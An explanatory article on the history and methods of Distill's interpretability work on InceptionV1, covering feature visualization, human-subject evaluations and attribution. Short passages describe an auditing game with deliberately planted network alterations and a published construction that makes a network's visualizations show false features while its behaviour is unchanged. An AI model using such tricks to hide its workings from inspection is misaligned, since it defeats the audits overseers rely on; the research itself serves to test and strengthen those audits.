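# Distill, OpenAI's Clarity team and the Circuits thread, 2017 to 2021

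## The people, the network and the basic terms

Distill was an online machine learning journal with interactive diagrams. It launched in March 2017 and went on hiatus in July 2021. It published much of the early work on reverse engineering vision networks, programs that learn from labelled photographs to sort new ones by what is in them. A small group of researchers wrote most of that work, first at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and later on OpenAI's Clarity team. Some of them also edited the journal.

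The group tried to explain one network neuron by neuron, and then connection by connection, whereas most attempts to explain a neural network look for a short account of why the whole thing behaves as it does. In his 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divided the plan into two steps that he called "not at all easy". The first is to understand all the neurons correctly, and the second is to understand the weights that connect them. Nobody can understand the weights without first understanding the neurons, much as nobody can follow a program without knowing what its variables stand for.

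### How a convolutional network works

A computer stores a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels is therefore a block of 224 × 224 × 3 numbers. A convolutional network passes this block through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the block it receives into a new one. Two dimensions of the new block still represent position in the picture, and the third lists channels instead of colours. Each channel holds the output of one detector, which the layer applies at every position. The number at one position in one channel is called an activation.

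A detector consists of weights. It takes a small window of the incoming block, say 3 by 3 positions with all the channels at those positions, multiplies each number in the window by a weight, and adds up the results. If $p$ is the incoming block, the activation of channel $c$ at position $(x, y)$ is

$$a_{x,y,c} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_{d} w_{c,d,i,j}\; p_{x+i,\,y+j,\,d}\Big)$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over the window, $d$ runs over the incoming channels, and $b_c$ is a constant. ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) replaces a negative total with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The weights do not depend on $x$ and $y$. That is what makes the operation a convolution, and it means that a detector for some pattern works equally well wherever in the picture the pattern turns up.

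For example, a 3 by 3 detector with weights of −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right responds to vertical edges only when the bright side is on the right. In a black-and-white picture, with 0 for black and 1 for white, the total is 3 where the left column of the window is black and the rest is white. On plain white, the positive and negative weights cancel, and the total is 0. Where the left column is white and the right one is black, the total is −3, which ReLU changes to 0.

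The next layer does the same thing to the activations of the edge detectors, so its detectors can respond to arrangements of edges, such as corners or curves. Without ReLU, stacking layers would gain nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) describes a progression from edges and corners, through components such as a door or a leaf, to whole buildings and trees. The final layer outputs one score for each class the network can assign ("beagle", "banana"), and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

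Engineers run millions of labelled photographs through the network and automatically adjust the weights until it classifies them correctly. This produces a working classifier, but no one can tell how it works just by reading its millions of weights.

### InceptionV1

Nearly all of the group's detailed work concerned one such network. *Going Deeper With Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network for classifying and locating objects. In the Distill articles it is called InceptionV1. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Over a hundred of those classes are dog breeds, which is why dogs turn up so often in what follows. The network has three ordinary convolutional layers followed by nine larger blocks, named mixed3a to mixed5b. Each block splits the computation into parallel branches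 with windows of different sizes, then stacks the branches' channels together as its output.

On the page that collects the Circuits articles, Distill puts InceptionV1 at around 10,000 unique neurons and describes this as few enough for a group effort to tackle. "Unique" means that a neuron repeated across positions in the image counts once. The block mixed4e, for instance, outputs 832 channels over a 14 by 14 grid. This gives 163,072 activations per image but only 832 detectors to explain, because each detector uses the same weights at every position.

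By 2020 InceptionV1 was about six years old and well behind the best classifiers. It appealed partly because its size was manageable and partly because of the time already spent on it. Olah calls it the obvious target "given our investment". Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who posts as evhub (2019), wrote up a series of conversations as *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. He reports that Olah thought InceptionV1 more interpretable than AlexNet, an older and weaker network, and expected models to keep becoming more interpretable for a while as they improved.

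Olah reported in his slides that the group understood about 3,000 of 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. These figures are the team's judgement of its own understanding, so they are best read as a progress report.

### From DeepDream to the hiatus

The line of work began with pictures that Mordvintsev and colleagues, all then at Google, made to check what an image classifier had learned. They started from random noise and changed it little by little so that the network gave it a higher and higher score for a class such as "banana". This worked badly until they also required the picture to have some of the statistics of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. The check could expose mistakes. One network's pictures of dumbbells included muscular arms, perhaps because its training photographs never showed a dumbbell without someone holding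 it.

The pictures that became famous came from a variant in which the researchers fed in an ordinary photograph, picked a layer, and repeatedly amplified whatever that layer already detected. A cloud that looked faintly like a bird became more birdlike, which activated the bird detectors more strongly, until a detailed bird appeared. Google released the code as DeepDream. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018), DeepDream grew into a small art movement, while the researchers returned to the original question and applied the same techniques to individual neurons.

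The later dates run as follows.

- 2016: Distill starts informally. A notice on the journal's home page, Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, gives its years of operation as 2016 to 2021.
- March 20, 2017: Carter and Olah (2017), in *Distill*, announce the journal from Google Brain, in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and others, as a venue for interactive work that ordinary journals could not print. Y Combinator's *Distill* names the two as founding editors and mentions articles already on the site at launch.
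- 2018: Chris Olah moves from Google Brain to OpenAI. He was still signing as a Google Brain research scientist on March 6, when Olah and Satyanarayan wrote, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Who is Chris Olah?*, has him leading OpenAI's interpretability team from that year.
- March 10, 2020: the Circuits thread opens, a series of short articles in Distill on the inner workings of vision networks. The ninth and last article came out in April 2021.
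- December 2020: Olah leaves OpenAI with several colleagues, who go on to found the AI company Anthropic.
- July 2, 2021: Distill (2021) announces a one-year hiatus, open to indefinite extension, with burnout among its volunteer editors as one of the reasons. The journal has not resumed.

Three accounts agree with a December 2020 date for Olah's departure from OpenAI, though none is perfect. OpenAI (2020) announced on December 29 that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues", but named none of them. Commenters under the forum post *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* reported that Olah had announced his own departure on Twitter. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (2021), the interviewer Rob Wiblin introduced Olah as having led OpenAI's interpretability team "until last December". Olah corrected only one thing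 in that introduction, his part in building the software library TensorFlow. But he also didn't correct a wrong founding date for Distill, so his silence about the December date is weak evidence by itself.

### The Clarity team

OpenAI's interpretability team was called Clarity by November 2019, when Hubinger described Olah as its leader. Olah's slides list the other members as Ludwig Schubert, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov. Shan Carter was at Google Brain when he co-founded Distill, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the Circuits thread, lists him at OpenAI. But Olah's slides, which he made after the thread had begun, put Carter among "our friends at other orgs", so he had presumably left OpenAI within months.

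The same essay ends with an account of who did what. In 2018, Olah began trying to explain neurons in terms of their weights, and built several of the tools for doing so. Goh extended the work and found the first pattern that recurred across circuits, the use of negative weights to make a neuron more specialized. Cammarata applied it to much larger and deeper circuits and studied in detail the neurons that respond to curves. Schubert analysed a less obvious family, neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture. Petrov, Carter, Schubert and Cammarata built the infrastructure. Chelsea Voss, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim joined the original six as participants in the thread.

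The team had aims beyond cataloguing a vision model. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes one of them as auditing, which meant finding problems in a network reliably, without relying on luck. To measure progress, the researchers played a game in which one of them altered a network, for example so that it labelled any image with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then had to work out the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the cases the network got wrong. A second aim, model diffing, was to compare two networks systematically by the concepts they had learned.

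In an essay on the field's history, Amodei describes Olah as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic program for opening the black box. Amodei co-founded Anthropic with Olah, so he is hardly neutral, but the scale of the InceptionV1 work supports the word "systematic". The team's dispersal is less well documented than its work. The announcements of December 2020 concern Amodei, Olah and others outside the group, and do not establish whether or when Schubert, Cammarata, Goh and Petrov left OpenAI. Cammarata was still helping to run Distill in July 2021, when he and Olah drafted the hiatus notice with Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam.

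### Neurons, features and circuits

In this literature, a neuron is a channel, which is one detector together with its activations at every position. The label 4b:409, for example, means channel 409 of the block mixed4b. Olah uses it as an example of a dog head detector because the photographs that activate it most show dogs' heads. Those photographs alone don't prove that it detects heads, since a detector for snouts, or for fur that grows only on heads, would respond to many of the same pictures.

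Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, which is a rule that assigns one number to each picture. They hold that a network's features correspond to directions in a layer. The activations of all the channels at a given position form a list $a$. A direction is a list of coefficients $v$ of the same length, and the strength of the feature is the weighted sum $v \cdot a$. If $v$ is 1 for one channel and 0 for the rest, the feature is a single neuron. As an example of a feature, in a network that Olah and Satyanarayan describe, detecting a floppy ear raises the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle".

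This is a weak claim so far, because any list of coefficients, even a random one, gives a number. People dispute whether the features are meaningful, that is, whether they respond to some property of the picture that a person could put into words. Olah and colleagues think the typical neuron does, and cite thousands of hours spent studying neurons. They also report that many researchers disagree. Some sceptics think these networks respond mainly to texture, and others think researchers have misread the neurons that look interpretable.

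Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues reject the idea that it detects a subtle quality shared by cats and cars, such as sleekness, because images made to excite the neuron contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items. Polysemantic neurons make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, which cannot be considered one at a time.

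A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them from one layer to the next. Because the layers are convolutions, each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Activity at a position excites the later neuron if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Olah and colleagues trace how one neuron in mixed4c detects cars, using wheel detectors in the lower part of its field and car window detectors in the upper part. Anyone can look up those weights, but understanding how they detect a car requires knowing that the earlier neurons respond to wheels and windows, so the work had to begin with finding out what a single neuron responds to.

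## Visualizing what a neuron responds to

The photographs that activate a neuron most can't settle what it detects, because things that occur together in the world also occur together in photographs, as the dog head detector 4b:409 showed. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) argued for generating an image from scratch instead. If a program changes pixels only to raise the neuron's activation, the image should leave out anything that merely accompanies the cause. Much of the later debate about the method is over whether this works in practice.

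Dumitru Erhan and colleagues had published the idea in 2009, and DeepDream was a variant of it. The 2017 article mainly contributed techniques for getting good pictures.

### Choosing an objective

The program needs a number to increase, which researchers call the objective. In the notation of the previous section, with $z_k$ for the network's raw score for class $k$ (its "logit"), the main options are these:

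| Objective | Number to maximize | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron at one position | $a_{x,y,c}$ | Seeing one copy of a pattern |
| Channel | $\sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,c}$ | Studying one feature anywhere in the picture |
| Layer (DeepDream) | $\sum_{x,y,c} a_{x,y,c}^2$ | Seeing what a whole layer responds to |
| Class logit | $z_k$ | Making an example of a class |
| Class probability | $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ | Making a picture the network assigns to one class over the others |

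Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* use the channel objective, which adds up a channel's activations across all positions, so the pattern often repeats across the image. The layer objective squares the activations. The gradient of $a^2$ is $2a$ times the gradient of $a$, so the detectors that are already most active have the most influence on the next change to the image. This feedback turned clouds into birds in DeepDream.

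Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better pictures of a class by optimizing its logit than by optimizing its probability, though probability looks like the natural choice. The usual explanation is that a probability can rise without any new evidence for the class. Suppose two classes each have a logit of 2, and so a probability of 50%. Lowering the second logit to −2 raises the probability of the first class to 98%, although the picture looks no more like that class than before. The article also mentions that probabilities may simply be harder to optimize.

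### Following the gradient

With the network's weights fixed, the program starts from a picture $x$ of random noise and repeatedly applies

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $f$ is the objective and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The derivative gives, for each number in the picture, how fast the objective would rise if that number rose slightly. Training uses derivatives in much the same way, but it adjusts the weights and leaves the pictures alone.

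For example, the edge detector from the previous section had weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. As long as its total is positive, the derivative for each pixel is that pixel's weight. Each step therefore darkens the left column and brightens the right one, until the left is black and the right is white. The middle column has no effect on the objective, so it stays as random noise.

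For a neuron several layers up, the derivatives depend on the current picture, so the program recomputes them at every step. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the procedure generally finds only a local maximum, a picture that no small change would improve. A different starting point can lead to a different picture.

Even with a carefully tuned step size, following the gradient alone produces fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the neuron. After enough steps, some of what the neuron detects usually appears too, but the noise dominates. The noisy patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes designed to make a network misclassify them.

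*Feature Visualization* traces part of the noise to layers that skip positions, though it doesn't claim a full explanation. Suppose a layer's windows are 3 pixels wide and start at every second pixel. They cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on. Pixels 3 and 5 each lie in two windows, while pixels 4 and 6 lie in only one. Alternate pixels therefore tend to get larger derivatives, which makes a checkerboard pattern in two dimensions. Pooling layers, which shrink a block by summarizing neighbouring activations, have a similar effect.

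### Keeping the noise out

One remedy is to penalize fine detail directly. The program can subtract a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels (their "total variation") or blur the picture a little at each step. Both methods reduce the noise but also weaken real edges. A bilateral filter, which smooths a picture while preserving its edges, does slightly better.

Another way to reduce noise is to shift, rotate or rescale the picture at random before each optimization step. A noise pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid loses its effect when the picture moves by a pixel, but an ear is still recognizable. Even small transformations help a lot.

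A third approach is to learn what real pictures look like. For example, researchers can train a second network, a generator, to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, and then optimize the list instead of the pixels. This gives the most photorealistic results, but it is hard to tell which parts of the picture reflect the neuron and which come from the generator.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place these methods on a spectrum from unconstrained optimization, which produces noise, to a search through real photographs, which brings back the misleading correlations that optimization was supposed to remove. A stronger constraint makes the picture more realistic but also more likely to contain things the neuron doesn't respond to.

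The article's main technical contribution was to change the coordinates in which the program takes its steps, a technique mathematicians call preconditioning. Any picture is a sum of waves, with slow waves making up broad areas of light and dark and fast waves making up fine detail. The program stores a coefficient $u_k$ for each frequency $k$ instead of storing pixels, and multiplies it by a fixed scale $s_k$ to get the strength of that wave. The scales are large for slow waves and small for fast ones, so that in typical photographs all the coefficients are about the same size.

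Suppose the objective rises at a rate $g_k$ as wave $k$ gets stronger. Its derivative with respect to $u_k$ is then $s_k g_k$, and a step changes the strength of the wave by $\eta s_k^2 g_k$. If $s_k$ is 1 for a slow wave and 0.1 for a fast one, the same $g_k$ changes the fast wave only a hundredth as much. (The article uses the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step for each coefficient separately, so there the ratio is closer to a tenth.) Unlike a penalty, this scaling still lets fast waves build up if the gradient keeps increasing them.

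Colours need similar treatment because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. The program measures these correlations in the training photographs and uses them to express each colour as three uncorrelated components.

Mordvintsev had found earlier that evening out the frequencies in the gradient greatly improved the pictures, and Olah recognized this as gradient ascent in a different set of coordinates. They could not settle whether the change only speeds up the optimization or also leads it to different maxima. Longer runs kept improving the pictures, which suggests that ordinary optimization is just very slow. But the new coordinates still seemed to reduce the noise without any other remedy.

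### The published recipe

Unless it notes otherwise, *Feature Visualization* uses the following procedure:

1. Choose an objective, and start from random noise in the frequency coordinates, with uncorrelated colours.
2. Convert the coefficients to pixels and pad the picture by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
3. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
4. Scale it by a factor drawn at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
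5. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
6. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels, then crop off the padding.
7. Run the network, compute the derivative of the objective with respect to the coefficients, and take one step with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05.
8. Repeat from the conversion to pixels, for 2,560 steps in all.

The code became Lucid, an open-source library. The article says that methods are hard to compare fairly because each has its own settings, and that the new pictures "seem a lot better". So its evidence for the recipe was how the pictures looked. A clear picture can still be a poor guide to what the neuron responds to, and only later experiments tested for that.

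### Getting more than one picture

A neuron may respond to several kinds of thing, and one optimized picture typically shows only one of them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimize several pictures at once and add a term that rewards them for differing from each other. They measure the difference with a Gram matrix, which researchers had already used to transfer the style of one picture to another. For each picture, its entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is

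$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,i}\; a_{x,y,j}$$

This is large when the two channels are strongly active in the same places. The diversity term is then

$$C = -\sum_{p}\sum_{q \neq p} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_p)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_q)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_p)\rVert\;\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_q)\rVert}$$

where $p$ and $q$ run over the pictures and "vec" writes a matrix out as one long list. Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The program maximizes $C$ together with the ordinary objective.

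Take a layer with two channels, say stripes and green, and only two positions. In picture A, the stripes channel has activations (2, 0) and the green channel (0, 1), so the stripes and the green are in different places. The Gram matrix, as a list, is (4, 0, 0, 1). In picture B, both channels have activations (1, 1), which gives (2, 2, 2, 2). The cosine similarity is

$$\frac{4\cdot 2 + 0\cdot 2 + 0\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 2}{\sqrt{17}\cdot 4} \approx 0.61$$

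The sum counts the pair in both orders, so $C \approx -1.21$. If B is replaced by a mirror image of A, with activations (0, 2) and (1, 0), its Gram matrix is the same as A's, so the similarity is 1 and $C = -2$. The original pair therefore scores higher. Moving the same pattern to another part of the picture doesn't raise $C$, because the Gram matrix doesn't depend on position.

For neuron 5a:9, the diversity term produces several types of ball. But the pressure to differ can also introduce unrelated things, such as eyes, and the term doesn't always divide examples as a person would. Separating footballs cleanly from golf and tennis balls would have been more useful.

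### A fur detector and a mixture

A single picture can mislead, as it does for neuron 4a:143. The ordinary visualization contains eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some pictures have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards. The pictures mainly have a fur-like texture in common. The dataset examples broadly support this reading, and include a spoon whose colour and texture are close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

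The eyes in the ordinary picture may have raised the activation a little, or they may have appeared by chance in that run. Either way, someone who saw only that picture would have described the neuron too narrowly. Real photographs, like the one of the spoon, also help because a neuron that detects dog heads would respond to the spoon differently from one that detects fur texture.

Adding the diversity term reveals that 4e:55, the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, responds to cats, foxes and cars, and dataset examples again support the result. The article calls such neurons "strange mixtures of ideas", not yet "polysemantic", and presents them as a sign that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

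If individual neurons aren't the right unit to study, the obvious alternative is a direction in activation space. The same method works with the weighted sum of activations $v \cdot a$ as the objective. For example, optimizing an image to activate both a neuron for black-and-white pictures and one for mosaics produces a black-and-white mosaic.

This makes it possible to ask whether single neurons are more meaningful than random directions. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random directions looked just as meaningful, but David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues found in 2017 that single neurons were interpretable more often. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions "often seem interpretable", but less often than neurons. It gives no rates, and the random directions it shows were hand-picked for being interpretable. This is fairly weak support for studying neurons one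 at a time, and the researchers admitted they had "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful directions.

### Do the pictures help people predict a neuron?

If a picture explains a neuron, someone who has seen it should be better at predicting how the neuron will respond. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues at the University of Tübingen tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed people reference images for a channel of InceptionV1, nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

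Some trials used optimized pictures as references, and others used real photographs from ImageNet. The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with optimized pictures and 92% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. Without any references, they were close to chance.

In a second experiment with the same arrangement, 23 participants scored 72% with feature visualizations and 91% with photographs. Photographs kept their advantage, although its size varied. With only one strongly activating reference, the scores fell to 64% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did slightly better on channels that the researchers had picked for their clear visualizations than on random ones, but the difference was not significant, so the choice of channels doesn't explain the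 result.

One objection is that the test favoured photographs, since the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how networks handle natural images. That seems fair for predicting a network's behaviour, but the experiment doesn't test the main argument for optimization, which was that it separates what causes a neuron to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Someone who wrongly takes a fur detector for a dog-head detector will still pick the photograph of a dog.

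Comments on this study, including some from Olah, helped prompt a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), according to its web page. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. Knowing that a neuron detects eyes rather than faces should help with this task.

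The study recruited 323 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing website. Participants scored 67% with optimized pictures as references and 60% with no references. They scored 66% or 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and optimized pictures, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63%.

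So optimized pictures gave people some information about causes, but no detectable advantage over photographs. But the test made an advantage hard to detect. Even two of the researchers who designed it scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, and a square of fixed size can't neatly cover an eye while leaving the rest of the face visible. A large advantage is therefore unlikely, but the test could have missed a small one.

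Both experiments used InceptionV1, the network for which researchers had tuned the method. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for 767 units from nine networks, and collected more than 130,000 responses. For every network, photographs helped participants more than optimized pictures did. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and optimized pictures tended to help less for more accurate networks. These results count against Olah's expectation, described in the previous section, that models would for a while become more interpretable as they improved.

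### Can the pictures be wrong?

People may be bad at reading these pictures. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked instead whether the pictures themselves reflect how a network handles photographs.

They began by building a network that gives false pictures on purpose. Take a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. Add a classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized picture, which is an easy distinction because the optimization starts from noise. Then define a new unit

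$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E))$$

with a very large $k$. For a photograph, the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During optimization, the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut. Applying this trick to the whole last layer of InceptionV1 reduced its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different trick, which needs no classifier, made all 512 units in a layer of another network look nearly identical without changing its accuracy at all.

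Nobody suspects InceptionV1 of containing such a circuit, but optimized pictures may still mislead if ordinary networks also process them along different paths from photographs. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures for the classes in InceptionV1's last layer and compared the activations they caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs. They set the scale so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and photographs of different classes score 0. The optimized pictures scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. Before that rise, a picture made for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane would be.

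This is the most worrying result for the method because it concerns an unmodified network. But Geirhos and colleagues checked the last layer, which they chose because the correct answer is known for each of its units. The check therefore provides little direct evidence about pictures made for a neuron such as 4a:143, which has far fewer layers below it.

They also prove that no picture of this kind can be guaranteed to show how a unit responds to other inputs. Even a perfect optimizer finds only the inputs where a function is highest and lowest, and very different functions can share those inputs. For example, if a unit's input is a single number between 0 and 1, one function might stay near 0 until the input reaches 0.99 and then climb to 1, while another climbs almost to 1 by 0.01 and rises slowly from there. Both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, but at 0.5 the first is near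 0 and the second is near 1. The proofs extend this to neural networks in general and show that, in the worst case, no method of predicting a new activation from the two extremes is better than always guessing the midpoint.

That rules out a guarantee, but the method can still be useful. People in the Tübingen experiments predicted activations better with optimized pictures than without them, so the pictures evidently carry some information about neurons in real networks.

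*Feature Visualization* had already said that the method by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and had used dataset examples to check its interpretations of the visualizations. Olah's later part in the debate seems to have been informal, since Geirhos and colleagues thank him for discussions. They also endorse his and his co-authors' advice to combine visualizations with other methods, but add that someone could manipulate a network's dataset examples too.

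### Newer methods and remaining uses

MACO, a later method meant to make better pictures, keeps the frequency coordinates but fixes the strength of each wave to that of a typical photograph, so the program can change only how the waves line up. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment on three networks, modelled on the Tübingen ones. People did significantly better with MACO's pictures than with those from the 2017 method, which did not differ significantly from having no pictures. The earlier disappointing results may therefore be due at least partly to the particular method used, rather than to the general idea of optimizing a picture.

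*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further and stops maximizing the activation. It argues that older methods often give repetitive patterns on modern networks because repetition is an easy way to raise the total activation. Its method adjusts the picture until the activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those caused by a set of real images, such as the patches that most activate the neuron. The pictures are much easier to recognize, but the method is closer to the photographic end of the spectrum, where correlations become a problem again. If most birds in the reference images stand on grass, a picture for a beak detector may contain grass. *VITAL* tries to prevent this by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen neuron, so the result depends partly on how well it can estimate those contributions.

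Other researchers have applied the 2017 tools to new targets. *SALVE* (2025) visualizes features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a layer's activations as combinations of a few features at a time. This is one way to choose which directions to look at. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain responses. Pictures for a brain region that responds to faces looked like faces in every run, but the picture with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. The paper recommends choosing representative pictures by eye from several runs. That is sensible for illustration, but using pictures chosen this way as evidence that the region responds to faces would be circular.

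Feature visualization is still useful for suggesting what a neuron might detect, particularly when researchers generate several diverse pictures and check them against photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploration but not for confirmation. It can also show things that photographs can't easily show, such as how a picture would have to change to activate an additional neuron, a use the Tübingen experiments did not test. It is a poor choice for the auditing the Clarity team had in mind if the network's builders might want to hide something. If the goal is only to predict which photographs will activate a neuron, looking at other photographs works better.

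## Combining visualizations and attribution in interactive diagrams

Feature visualization shows what activates a neuron, but not whether the neuron was active on a particular photograph or whether its activity affected the network's answer. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (March 2018), Olah, Satyanarayan and five co-authors built interactive diagrams of InceptionV1 to address both questions. The diagrams combine feature visualization with attribution, which estimates how much one part of a network contributed to another, and with a method for sorting many thousands of activations into a few groups. Mordvintsev had made early demonstrations in 2015. Olah added attribution in 2017, and Satyanarayan, then a visiting researcher at Google Brain, created most of the final diagrams.

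### Semantic dictionaries

Olah and Satyanarayan point out that knowing neuron 538 was slightly active at one position in a layer isn't very helpful, even to experts. A semantic dictionary replaces the neuron's number with its feature visualization. The program runs a photograph through the network, picks a position, sorts the neurons by their activation there, and shows their visualizations in that order. For a photograph of a dog, the list might start with pictures of a floppy ear, a snout and some fur.

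Words can be poor labels for neurons. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to differ in how droopy or long the ear is and in what surrounds it, and the label "floppy ear" would hide those differences. Other patterns are familiar but have no short name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

A semantic dictionary's usefulness depends on its pictures. Olah and Satyanarayan used optimized pictures to avoid misleading correlations, but noted that other kinds would work too. The later Tübingen experiments suggest that photographs would have helped readers more, at least with predicting when a neuron responds.

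### Choosing what to show

With 163,072 activations in mixed4e alone, any readable diagram has to combine or omit most of them. There are four main ways to divide them up:

| Unit | What the reader learns | What the reader misses |
|---|---|---|
| One position, all channels | What the layer detected at that place | Which detectors mattered |
| One channel, all positions | How much one detector mattered | Where it mattered |
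| One activation | Which detector mattered, and where | The overall picture, because there are too many to read |
| A group of channels and positions | Which detectors were active together, and where | Whatever doesn't fit into the groups |

To show positions, the program makes one picture from the whole list of activations at each position and arranges the pictures in a grid. It can also enlarge pictures where the activations are stronger. For a single photograph, grids for successive layers show the progression from edges to parts of objects.

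### Attribution by activation times gradient

Researchers usually display attribution as a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that contributed most to the network's answer. Olah and Satyanarayan objected that a pixel means little without its neighbours and that its value changes with the brightness of the photograph. They also objected that a standard map covers only one class at a time. They wanted to know instead whether a floppy ear detected at some position mattered to the answer, so they applied attribution to the hidden layers, which lie between the pixels and the class scores.

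They used a simple formula. If $a_i$ is an activation and $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, the estimated contribution is

$$A_{i \to k} = a_i\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_i}$$

An activation's contribution to a logit is the activation multiplied by the rate at which the logit rises as the activation increases. The contribution of a channel or position is the sum of its activations' contributions.

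Suppose the logit for "Labrador retriever" is $z = 2e + s - 3w$, where $e$, $s$ and $w$ are the activations of detectors for floppy ears, snouts and whiskers. If $e = 3$, $s = 2$ and $w = 1$, the ear detector contributes 6, the snout detector 2 and the whisker detector −3. These contributions add up to the logit, 5. The attribution is exact here because each activation affects the logit independently of the others.

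The formula fails when the effects interact. Suppose an ear and a snout count as evidence only when their combined activation exceeds 4, so that $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + s - 4)$. With the same activations, $z$ is 1 and both derivatives are 1, so the formula attributes 3 to the ear and 2 to the snout. But removing either one would lower the logit by only 1.

The opposite error happens when either piece of evidence is enough on its own. Take $z = \min(1, e + s)$ with $e = s = 1$. A slight increase in either activation doesn't change the logit $z$, so both attributions are 0, even though removing both would lower the logit from 1 to 0. Adding the detectors one at a time doesn't determine how to divide the credit, because whichever is added first gets all of it. Researchers call this path dependence.

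Some layers of InceptionV1 use max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring activations. The derivative then goes entirely to the largest one, even if another was almost as large, and the maps become noisy. To make their maps of positions cleaner than the plain formula would, Olah and Satyanarayan shared the derivative among the inputs in proportion to their activations and cancelled out the remaining checkerboard pattern.

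### The Labrador's ears

The article's opening diagram compares two possible classifications, "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat", for a photograph of a puppy and a kitten. The program estimates how much each channel of mixed4d contributed to the two logits and shows pictures of the channels that contributed most. Moving the cursor over a picture shows where in the photograph that channel was active.

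Floppy-ear detectors are among the evidence for the Labrador, so a reader can see what the network detected, where it was, and which answer it supported. In another diagram, clicking on a channel shows which channels in the layer below contributed to it and which channels it supports in the layer above. The program calculates this with the same formula, using a later activation in place of the logit.

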